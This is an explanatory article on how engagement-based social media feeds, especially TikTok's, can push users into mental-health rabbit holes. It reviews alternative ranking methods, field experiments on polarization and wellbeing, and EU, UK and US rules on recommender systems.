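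Mental health videos came to fill about 45 per cent of the feed for accounts that lingered on them, whichever phrases the accounts had searched for. The share was 11 to 13 per cent for accounts that skipped them and 16 to 20 per cent for those that treated all videos alike. Among the accounts that lingered, those that had asked for help got more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, and those that had expressed distress got the reverse. But every group got some harmful videos, including ones about suicide and self-harm.

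The levelling off at 45 per cent suggests that TikTok limits how much of the feed one topic can fill, or at least mixes in other topics. Jamie and colleagues also conclude that a single search has a lasting effect on the feed. The evidence for that is weaker because every account began with a search, so nobody can say how much of the remaining 11 to 20 per cent TikTok would have shown to any new user. The labels for harmful videos were also rough, since a language model assigned them and they matched a human checker's labels only moderately well.

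*Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) describes tests by Amnesty International in which a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. TikTok disputes such findings, and has also rejected a preliminary finding by the European Commission about the same risk. *AutoLike* (2025) cites a survey of 78 TikTok users at an Italian eating-disorder centre for children and adolescents, in which 43 per cent said the app had shown them unsolicited content promoting eating disorders as a way of life. The respondents were patients and may have looked at related videos before, so the figure is weak evidence about teenagers in general.

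The loop doesn't depend on the topic. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) used automated accounts that simulated an interest in gaming or food, and Jamie and colleagues cite it as showing that a distinct bubble can form within the first 200 videos. For most interests, that is what users want from the app. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that such audits are hard to reproduce and that their results hold only for a short time, so the 45 per cent figure describes one week in January 2026 and may not hold for TikTok at other times.

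### The Molly Russell inquest

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died from an act of self-harm in November 2017. In her last six months she saved, shared or liked 16,300 posts on Instagram, of which 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide, according to Malay Mail (2023). That is about 13 per cent, or 11 to 12 posts a day. These counts don't include posts she only looked at.

At the 2022 inquest into Molly Russell's death, Meta executive Elizabeth Lagone said she believed that posts her family thought encouraged suicide had been safe for Molly to see. The Independent's *Molly Russell inquest* (2022) prints in full the conclusion of the coroner, Andrew Walker, who considered the posts' combined effect. He found that the platforms' algorithms had in some circumstances led to "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some of which Molly had not requested. Some of the material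 romanticised self-harm or discouraged her from talking to people who might have helped. He concluded that this material had probably contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

Some of the posts should never have reached a child, and a stricter threshold might have stopped them. Walker described others as merely negative or depressing, and objected that the sites gave a limited view "without any counterbalance of normality". Removing individual posts wouldn't necessarily fix that fault in the selection. In his report to the companies and the government, he urged a review of the algorithms. According to Leigh Day's *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action* (2022), he also recommended considering an independent regulator.

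X's ranking already lowers the score of repeated posts by the same author. Engineers could similarly lower the score of each additional video about depression, and lower it further for children. The ranking would need to treat supportive videos differently, or it would also hide the advice that someone who searched for "depression help" wanted. A classifier would have to distinguish supportive videos from harmful ones, and the platform would have to decide whether it was worse to demote a supportive video or to keep recommending a harmful one.

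## Ranking by other values, and what field experiments found

A ranking formula needs a measure of value other than the reactions a post provokes before it can favour a supportive video over a harmful one. Companies and researchers have tried asking users about posts, letting users say which values they want to see, and looking for posts that people on opposing sides both approve of. Each measure can be added to the score as an extra term with its own weight. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues list dozens of values that a recommender system might serve, from mental health to free expression. They point out that these values conflict, that what suits one group may harm another, and that short-term and long-term benefits differ. Because of these trade-offs, someone still has to decide how much weight each measure gets.

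### Asking users about what they have just seen

Because few users answer surveys, a platform that ranks by survey answers has to predict what everyone else would have said. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains how Facebook does this for Reels, its short videos. Each day the app picks some viewing sessions at random and asks users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", which they answer on a scale of 1 to 5. Engineers reduce the answers to yes or no, then reweight them to correct for some kinds of people answering more often than others. A small model learns to predict the answer, largely from the main system's predictions about likes, shares and so on. It outputs the probability that the user is satisfied with the video, which becomes one more input to the final score.

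Such a term can reverse the order of the two posts in the earlier example. With X's August weights and no bonus for friends, a stranger's provocation scored 0.12 and a friend's news 0.08. Suppose a model also predicts a 70 per cent chance that the user would call the friend's news worth seeing, and a 15 per cent chance for the provocation. If this prediction has a weight of 0.1, the friend's news ranks first, by 0.145 to 0.139. If the weight is below about 0.09, the provocation still ranks first.

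Meta previously used a rule of thumb to guess which videos matched a user's interests, and 48.3 per cent of the videos it picked were correct matches. The new model, which draws on surveys asking people what they liked, raised that to 63.2 per cent. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ones fell by 6.84 per cent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent.

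The model is still wrong about more than a third of the videos it picks. Meta says it works less well for people with little history on the platform, and that who gets and answers the survey is still biased. A bigger limitation is the question itself, because a depressed teenager might truthfully answer 5 for a video about despair that matches her interests very well. Meta could ask whether she was glad she had watched it, but the answers might then favour a feed that she used less. Ranking by stated preferences can also narrow what people see. When Milli and colleagues tried it, users saw fewer tweets from the other political side.

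### What users want in the long run

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) proposes that platforms serve users' considered, forward-looking preferences. It ranks the settings users choose for themselves as the best evidence of those preferences, but only a fraction of users ever change their settings. For everyone else, a platform can look at which accounts they follow, survey them, or predict their survey answers from other people's. The institute also suggests that a ranking is failing users if many of them regret their time on the platform or say they have lost control of it, however much they use the platform.

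Long-term value is a goal with no set formula, but a company could test two sets of weights for several months and keep the one that users regretted less. According to industry experience, users take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking, so after a two-week test a company could easily choose a feed that people binge on and then abandon. But few product teams want to wait three months to decide on a small change, such as lowering a weight from 5 to 4, and by then they will have changed other things too.

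Some academics have worked with Meta on a more direct approach, in which volunteers give feedback over several months and Facebook adjusts each person's feed in response. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes the plan, but the researchers don't seem to have published any results.

### Letting users choose the values

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a feed that ranks posts by the values they express. They used the same 19 basic values as Epstein and colleagues, which come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His theory arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motive, while values on opposite sides, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict. A language model, GPT-4o, rates each post from 0 to 6 on every value. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and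 1, and the score of a post is

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉,

where w is the user's weight for a value and v is the post's rating on it. If a user sets tradition at 1 and personal security at 0.25, a post that expresses tradition weakly, with a rating of 2, scores 2. A post that expresses security as strongly as possible scores only 1.5.

The model's ratings were on average 0.95 points away from the human consensus, slightly closer than those of a typical human rater, which were 1.07 points away. In the first experiment, 141 American users of X saw two versions of their own feed side by side and chose the one that contained more of a value they held strongly. They were right in 76.1 per cent of trials. More than a third got all four trials right, compared with the 6 per cent expected from guessing. They always recognised a feed that favoured protecting nature, but did no better than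 chance with one that favoured not upsetting people.

In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. The more values they adjusted, the harder they found it to recognise the resulting feed, though this effect levelled off. The new order was almost uncorrelated with X's own (average rank correlation 0.06).

The rating scale gives a post 0 for caring both when it has nothing to do with caring and when it is cruel. A user who turns caring up will therefore see more kind posts near the top, but a post mocking refugees will rank no lower than a photograph of food. Posts that talk about values also score higher, so a sermon on kindness might get a 6 and a friend's message that she is out of hospital a 2. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues could only reorder posts that X had already chosen for the main feed, so anything that X's engagement ranking had left out stayed out.

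People may also find it easier to describe what they want in conversation than with 19 sliders. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants disliked about a quarter fewer posts in feeds they built through an interview than in feeds they specified with a simpler manual method. A more structured form did not clearly improve on the simpler method. The interview also seemed to make participants fussier, probably because they had to work out exactly what they wanted.

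None of these tests measured whether people were better off after using the new feed over time. People can recognise a value in a feed, or approve of its posts, without being better off for using it.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking favours items that people approve of across a divide. The best-known system of this kind is Community Notes, which lets users of X add notes to misleading posts and rate each other's notes as helpful or unhelpful. Stefan Wojcik and colleagues described the method in 2022, when the programme was still called Birdwatch. It predicts the rating that a user *u* will give a note *n* as

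r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the average of all ratings, and i_u measures how generous the rater is. The terms f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. If both are on the same side, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. The note's own term, i_n, measures how helpful people find the note after the model has allowed for their viewpoints.

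The system finds the viewpoints that best explain who agrees with whom, without any labels for left or right. In American data, these viewpoints largely match party politics. The fitting procedure also penalises large values of i more heavily than large values of f, so it attributes as much approval as it can to shared viewpoint and only the remainder to the note itself. In the basic version of the model, X shows a note if i_n is at least 0.40.

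In an invented example, μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and raters on the left have a viewpoint of −1 and those on the right +1. Ratings run from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful, and the example omits the penalties.

| | Left's average | Right's average | Raters on the left | Simple average | Note's own term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Note B | 1.0 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.91 | 0.35 |

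Note B has the higher simple average, but only because most of its raters were on the left. X would show note A and not note B. A group can't push a note through just by turning up in large numbers, which is an advantage over counting likes.

But the model measures agreement rather than accuracy, so an accurate note about an election result stays hidden if one side rejects it. A false post can also spread widely before a note gets the ratings it needs from both sides.

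A feed has even less time, because it must rank new posts before many people have reacted to them. Designers therefore often predict cross-party approval from the text alone, and the accuracy of those predictions depends on how well a model captures each side's views. Hiding conflict can also mislead people. In *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, a bridging algorithm on a simulated platform reduced moral and emotional political content, but participants then underestimated how common some of it was.

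### Five new rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest field test of such ideas. The researchers recruited American adults who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer and asked them to install a browser extension. The extension sent the top posts of each feed to the researchers' server, which rearranged them and sent them back. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so everyone had the same delay. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through a presidential election, and the analysis covers the 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week.

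Two of the five rankings only reordered posts and comments. One moved up those with bridging qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and the other also moved down insults and outrage. The other three rankings brought in new posts. One replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that challenge stereotypes, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California. Another replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. The last added stories from 95 reliable news outlets with a range of political leanings.

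The table gives the effects in standard deviations. An asterisk marks results that pass the usual 5 per cent test of statistical significance.

| Ranking | Polarization | Experience of the platforms | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Bridging posts up, toxic posts down | −0.042* | −0.016 | 0.003 |
| Posts that challenge stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | 0.013 |
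| Posts for both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Added news | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 |

Polarization here means affective polarization, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. Participants rated both parties on a scale of 0 to 100, and the new rankings narrowed the gap by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues note that the gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so this would undo two and a half years of growth, though the change is less than 4 per cent of the participants' average gap of about 40 points. Roughly half of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which some people would not count as progress.

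The result could also be partly luck. The researchers planned to test ten main outcomes. Even if none of the rankings had any effect, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of ten independent tests would pass at the 5 per cent level. All five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, but this is weaker support than it looks because they were all compared with the same control group.

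The evidence that people had a slightly worse time is statistically stronger. The experience index covered whether participants had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something they thought was bad for the world. The rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes lowered it most. They put unfamiliar political posts in people's feeds during a bitter election, and those that challenged stereotypes also removed posts that people may have valued. Adding news reduced polarization about as much as any ranking but worsened people's experience the most, so a platform that adopted it would give up some of its users' enjoyment for a benefit to society.

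Daily time fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X, about a tenth of the time participants spent there on their computers. The increase suggests that X's own ranking wasn't the best even for keeping people on the site. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford quotes Stray as saying that the team doesn't know why X was different.

Wellbeing didn't change. The estimate for all five rankings together was −0.003 standard deviations, and the true effect probably lies between −0.04 and 0.03. But participants spent only about eight and a half minutes a day on these platforms on their computers, and the extension couldn't reorder the feeds on their phones. One of the wellbeing questions was whether they woke up feeling fresh and rested, which such brief exposure to a new order of posts is unlikely to change.

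### Turning hostile posts up and down

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues had already used a browser extension to rerank feeds on X. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science* in 2025, they used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, they moved these posts down for some of their 1,256 participants and up for others. People who saw fewer of them felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by about the same amount.

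The effect reversed when the treatment did, which is good evidence that hostile posts cause some hostility. Ten days is too short to show whether the change lasts. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge used different rankings, but it found an effect of similar size after months of treatment, which makes lasting change more plausible.

Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers could replace the ranking on every device. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a Bluesky experiment led by William Brady, with 2,000 American partisans over the eight weeks around the 2024 election. Participants got a feed ranked by engagement, a list of the newest posts, or a feed that held back toxic posts and the most prolific posters.

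Compared with the newest-first list, the engagement feed contained about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80 per cent more afterwards. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they didn't post, like or share any differently. After the election, people with the feed that held back extreme users enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did.

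This is the most encouraging result for redesign, because the less toxic feed was also more pleasant. However, it does not show that wellbeing improved, and Bluesky's users lean left. The researchers also built the engagement feed themselves, so it only approximates what X or Facebook would show.

### Chronological feeds

A simpler remedy is to drop ranking and show the newest posts first. Academics working with Meta tried this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. *Bonsai* (2025) reports that roughly chronological feeds cut the time people spent on Facebook by 20 per cent and on Instagram by 10 per cent. Yet the academics found no measurable change in polarization or political attitudes. They also found none when they removed reshared posts or showed people less content from like-minded sources.

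For a while, these results were the best evidence that ranking hardly affects what people think. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out that after the election, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The study was therefore partly comparing a chronological feed with this modified algorithm rather than the usual one.

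Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found another reason for caution in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they paid American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, and 4,965 people finished. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching the other way changed none of these opinions.

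The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appeared in the feed after the algorithm was turned off, and this seems to explain the result. So an experiment that turns off a ranking doesn't measure all of its effects. The finding also weakens the Knight-Georgetown Institute's suggestion that the accounts people follow reveal their lasting preferences, because the algorithm influenced which accounts they followed.

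Neither switch had a significant effect on wellbeing or affective polarization. The group that switched the algorithm on is more informative about wellbeing, because its members weren't using the algorithmic feed when the study began. But it contained only about 1,200 people, all of whom had opted out of X's default feed, and they may be unusually good at looking after themselves online.

### Leaving altogether

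Other experiments took people off a platform entirely. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid people to deactivate one of the two before the 2020 election. Some stayed off for six weeks, while a control group stayed off for only the first week. Six weeks without Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.041. An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

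Reason (2025) lists several objections. The questions weren't clinically validated measures of depression or anxiety, and the weeks before a presidential election aren't typical. Fewer than 1 per cent of the people invited completed the study. The Instagram result isn't statistically significant once corrected for multiple tests. According to PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*, a review that pooled experiments on giving up social media found no significant effect on good moods, bad moods or satisfaction with life.

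A better ranking could benefit users more than quitting does. Someone who leaves Instagram stops seeing the videos that upset her but also loses touch with her friends there, and the two effects may nearly cancel out. A ranking that removed the upsetting videos and kept her friends' posts could do her more good, though no experiment has measured how much more.

### What these trials could have missed

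An average can hide serious harm to a few people. If a feed lowers wellbeing by half a standard deviation, a substantial drop, in 2 per cent of its users and has no effect on anyone else, the average effect is 0.01 standard deviations. Given its margin of error, the smallest average effect the Prosocial Ranking Challenge could reliably detect was about 0.05, five times as large. On a platform with a billion users, 2 per cent would be 20 million people.

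Researchers can look for such people by analysing subgroups, but they have to choose the right ones. Stray and colleagues found no clear effect on wellbeing in any subgroup by party, race or gender. They don't report results for people whose wellbeing was low at the start, the obvious group to worry about. Allcott and colleagues found that women under 25 accounted for the benefit of leaving Instagram, and people over 35 for the benefit of leaving Facebook. This analysis was exploratory, so it is a reason to run a new trial with young women, not proof that they gain the most.

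Rare events are even harder to detect. If a feed doubled the rate of some grave harm from 1 in 1,000 people to 2 in 1,000 over six months, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge had fewer than 10,000 people across all six groups, and only 3,739 answered its final survey. Six months is long for a field experiment but much shorter than the years a child may spend on these platforms.

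Trials also change the feeds or habits of scattered individuals while everyone they know carries on as before. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, considers this the most important limitation of the evidence. Critics of social media mostly worry about what happened when nearly all American teenagers adopted it, which altered friendships and the wider culture. A girl who quits alone still lives in that culture, and her friends are still on their phones. Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, argues that many people use these platforms only because others do, and would be better off if everyone used them less. If so, an experiment on individuals will underestimate the benefit of a change for everyone.

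People who write posts also adapt when a platform changes its ranking formula for all users. Stray and colleagues expect this to increase the effect of their rankings, since politicians and journalists would have less reason to provoke. That is plausible, though writers might equally learn to imitate whatever the bridging classifier scores highly, just as they learned to write posts that drew replies.

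Nearly all the field experiments described here took place in the United States, several around an election. Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe*, expect the effects of social media to differ between countries. They have run pilots with 894 people in three countries and plan a much wider experiment.

### Whether engagement ranking harms wellbeing

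There is little evidence that engagement ranking makes the average adult miserable over a few months. Two large experiments changed the ranking and measured wellbeing, and neither found a significant effect. Even quitting Facebook for six weeks made only a small difference. If engagement ranking made the typical user miserable, we would expect larger effects, even allowing for the eight minutes a day in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. There is better evidence that engagement ranking shows people more hostile politics than they would otherwise see, and that this makes them dislike the other side slightly more.

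These experiments hardly test the separate claim that it seriously harms a minority. The World Happiness Report (2026) argues this about adolescents, especially those who spend five or more hours a day on social media, and says the harm is often greater for girls. Stray and colleagues recruited only adults. A finding of no average effect among them is compatible both with the coroner's conclusion about Molly Russell and with her case being extremely rare.

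Much of the World Happiness Report's discussion is about heavy social media use in general, and even a sound finding about heavy use wouldn't show how much of the harm came from the ranking. A better test would take users who linger on videos about depression, limit how many more such videos the feed shows to a randomly chosen group of them, and compare how the two groups felt months later. Researchers using a browser extension would struggle to find enough people, and most teenagers watch on their phones anyway. The platforms have enough users. Meta tested its survey model for Reels on more than 10 million, over 200 times as many as it would take to detect a doubling of a harm that affects one user in a thousand.

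## What the law requires of a feed

A company with enough users to run such a trial has little commercial reason to do so. In the EU, the Digital Services Act gives the largest platforms a legal reason to look for this kind of harm. To enforce the act, regulators have to show that a company assessed a risk badly or did too little to reduce it, but they don't have to prove that a feed injured a particular person.

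### The duties that affect ranking

The strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. TikTok has 170 million, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026).

Article 27 also covers smaller platforms, except those run by the very smallest companies. A platform must state the "main parameters" of its recommender system in its terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria for choosing posts and the reasons for their relative importance. It must also explain any options users have for changing these parameters. The article doesn't require numbers, so a company could write that comments count for more than likes because they show stronger interest, without saying whether a comment counts twice as much or thirty times as much.

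Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer a version of each feed that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict what someone likes or will do. This version need not be chronological. TikTok's shows videos that are popular in the user's area and around the world. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make Facebook and Instagram save Dutch users' choice of the unprofiled feed, because the apps kept switching people back. Even when an app saves the choice, most people never change their settings, so they see whichever feed the company has made the default.

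Under Article 28, platforms that minors can use must give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines advise platforms to rely more on what children say they want to see than on how they behave. In July 2026 the Commission cited the guidelines in a preliminary finding that TikTok should stop recommending minors' own videos to other users through its main feed, "For You".

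Articles 34 and 35 matter most for ranking. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, minors, and people's physical and mental wellbeing. The assessment must consider how their recommender systems contribute to these risks. Article 35 requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks, which may include changing the recommender system. Free expression is one of the rights they must protect, so they can't simply remove every sad video.

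### From a preliminary finding to a decision

When the Commission thinks a very large platform has broken these rules, it issues preliminary findings. The company can then inspect the evidence and reply, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. The case may end with no further action, with commitments that the Commission makes legally binding, or with a decision that the company broke the law. Such a decision can carry a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

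Enforcing the Digital Services Act takes a long time. The European Commission issued its first fine under the act, €120 million for X, in December 2025, 17 months after its preliminary findings. The fine concerned paid blue ticks, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not ranking. In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings in a case about how Meta's users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. That case ended 13 months later with binding commitments that Meta has four months to carry out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

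In 2026 the Commission issued three preliminary findings that would require changes to how feeds work. By the start of December, it had made no final decision on any of them.

### Endless scrolling on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, objecting to its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission argued that a constant supply of new videos puts users into "autopilot mode" and weakens their self-control. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It also said that users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools and that parents needed time and skill to set up the parental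 controls.

The Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

Five months later, on 10 July, the Commission reached much the same view of Facebook and Instagram. Its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) calls for Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks, and make its recommender systems "less engagement-oriented". In February, the Commission had not said in which direction TikTok should adapt its ranking.

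Meta disagreed and pointed to the Teen Accounts it had launched since the investigation began. These let parents block access at night and limit daily use to 15 minutes, according to a news report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Some evidence suggests that Meta's optional tools achieve little. According to SBS, internal documents shown to a jury in California put adoption at 1.8 per cent for Take a Break, which reminds users to stop scrolling, and 8.7 per cent for Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night. But these figures are of little use in judging Teen Accounts, which protect teenagers automatically. The Commission argues that teenagers can easily dismiss even the time-management tools that Meta turns on by default, but it doesn't state in its announcement how often they do.

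### TikTok's "For You" feed

The finding of 6 November deals with ranking more directly. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that Commission officials described it as the first time EU regulators had challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender system. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and system design experts. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, because they were concerned about repetition. They also obtained internal documents and data, and said they didn't need the exact algorithm.

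The Commission argues that TikTok treats watching and liking as signs of interest, even when the subject is weight loss or sadness, and then recommends more of the same. TikTok tries to vary the feed, but the Commission thinks it still repeats similar videos too often. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly. Tapping "not interested" may not be enough either, because the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over that choice, according to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).

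A feed can keep ranking sad videos first even after a user taps "not interested" on one. Suppose the feed adds 0.01 to a video's score for each second of predicted watch time. If she is likely to watch a sad video for 30 seconds and a cooking video for 10, they score 0.30 and 0.10. If her tap takes 0.10 off the sad video and all similar ones, they still score 0.20 and stay ahead. The penalty has to be more than 0.20 to change the order, and the longer she tends to watch such videos, the larger it has to be.

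The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to choose recommendations, make the controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok said the findings were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users direct control. It can still reply formally.

The Commission is probably right that viewing time drives repetition. In Jamie and colleagues' test, accounts that lingered on mental health videos got far more of them than accounts that skipped them. It is less clear that removing viewing time as a signal would solve the problem, because a feed can also learn from likes and searches. Many people also watch without tapping anything, so the system would learn mainly from the most active users. A more modest change would be to make a tap on "not interested" block similar videos for a month, regardless of how long the user was predicted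 to watch them.

### Whether the act covers addictive design

The law firm Slaughter and May objects that the act neither defines nor prohibits addictive design, and that a separate law on the subject, the Digital Fairness Act, is coming. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) also calls the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable. Edward Taelman, a partner at the law firm Crowell & Moring, said the Commission was in effect telling TikTok to design a less "attractive" app.

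The Commission can still act against addictive design without a ban, because the act names harm to wellbeing as a systemic risk and lists changes to interfaces and recommender systems among its measures. An app can hold people's attention for longer while giving them less of what they value, so a less "attractive" app isn't necessarily a worse one. The stronger part of the objection is that nobody can tell from the act how much scrolling or repetition is too much.

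*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk report. In the report, TikTok acknowledges that repeated videos on one theme can harm people even if each video is within its rules, and says it uses "dispersion" models to break up such runs. TikTok doesn't say in the report how much repetition it allows, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

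TikTok rates the remaining risk as medium, partly because of how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so counting removals can't show whether it works. A more useful measure would be how many users still see, say, five videos about depression in a row. The report also gives a single rating to a category of risks that includes extended use and social comparison as well as repetition.

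### Children's feeds in Britain

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 is more specific about what children shouldn't see. Since July 2025, services that children are likely to use have had to assess the risks to children and use proportionate systems to protect them. Services must prevent children from seeing pornography and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. They must also protect at-risk age groups from other harmful content, such as bullying and serious violence.

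The regulator, Ofcom, has turned these duties into instructions for ranking. Under its code, riskier services should keep the first kind of content out of children's feeds and make the second kind less prominent. Ofcom also recognises that content that is about depression or stigmatises body types can be harmful. Companies that follow the code count as complying with the duties. Breaching the duties can lead to a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

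This gives companies a clearer target than the EU's act does. It also makes them depend on classifiers, which have trouble distinguishing a video that promotes self-harm from one by someone who has recovered. The main duties protect only children, so an adult with an eating disorder has much less protection. By July 2026 the government had announced plans to ban social media for under-16s and was considering overnight curfews and breaks in infinite scrolling for under-18s, according to Slaughter and May.

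### American laws on "addictive feeds"

New York and California passed laws in 2024 against showing minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Broadly, this means a feed that selects or ranks posts using information about the user or the user's device. A list of the newest posts from accounts the child follows is still legal. Both laws apply whether or not a particular feed does harm, so they are simpler to enforce but also restrict feeds that rank helpful posts first. New York's law was to take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issued final rules, and her office published draft rules in September 2025.

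Courts have disagreed about how far the First Amendment's protection of free speech extends to ranking. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts according to its own content standards. It left open whether the same is true of an algorithm that responds only to what users do. In September 2024, a federal judge blocked a Utah law that would have turned off autoplay and endless scrolling for minors. A year later, a federal appeals court refused to block California's rule on feeds. It held that whether a feed is expressive depends on how it works, so the trade group NetChoice couldn't get the rule blocked for every company at once. The court did block another part of the law, which would have hidden the number of likes from minors by default.

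The ruling left companies free to challenge the law individually. Their chances may depend on how their feeds rank posts. A feed that ranks purely by predicted clicks has a weaker claim to be the company's speech than one that demotes insults because the company disapproves of them. A law requiring platforms to promote posts with bridging qualities would probably be harder to defend than a ban on using children's data, because the state would be choosing which speech to favour.

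### What a careful feed would be

British law and the new UN rules compare a driverless car with a careful and competent human driver. That standard is vague, but an examiner can sit in the car and judge its driving. A feed has no equivalent human standard, because nobody selects videos individually for 170 million people. The closest comparison is a newspaper editor, who chooses the same front page for every reader. Harm from a feed can also build up over months, alongside trouble at home or at school, whereas a crash happens at a particular time and place.

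One possible benchmark is a chronological feed, which lists the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. A ranked feed would have to leave users no worse off than this. Companies could test this easily, but the standard is low, like requiring a self-driving car to match the average driver. It also ignores how users came to follow those accounts, many of which the algorithm may have suggested. A teenager who follows thirty accounts about extreme dieting can still see post after post about it in a chronological feed.

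Another benchmark is what users want when they think about it. The Commission's proposals for TikTok move in this direction, and Dittmer goes further, arguing that feeds should by default follow the preferences users expressly signal. This would protect a user who taps "not interested" and gets more of the same. It would do less for a teenager so unwell that she asks for videos about despair. It also would not protect other people if a user, after careful thought, wanted a feed full of insults about them.

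A third possible benchmark is that a feed must not add to the harm suffered by vulnerable users, even if it benefits most people. Britain's draft principles for driverless cars contain a similar rule against a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. This benchmark best fits the duties in Articles 34 and 35 and the harm that field experiments on average users can miss. But a platform that treated vulnerable people differently would have to work out who was depressed, probably from what they watched, and many of them would object to that. The platform could avoid this by limiting runs of similar videos for everyone, though people who post about their own illness would lose some of their audience.

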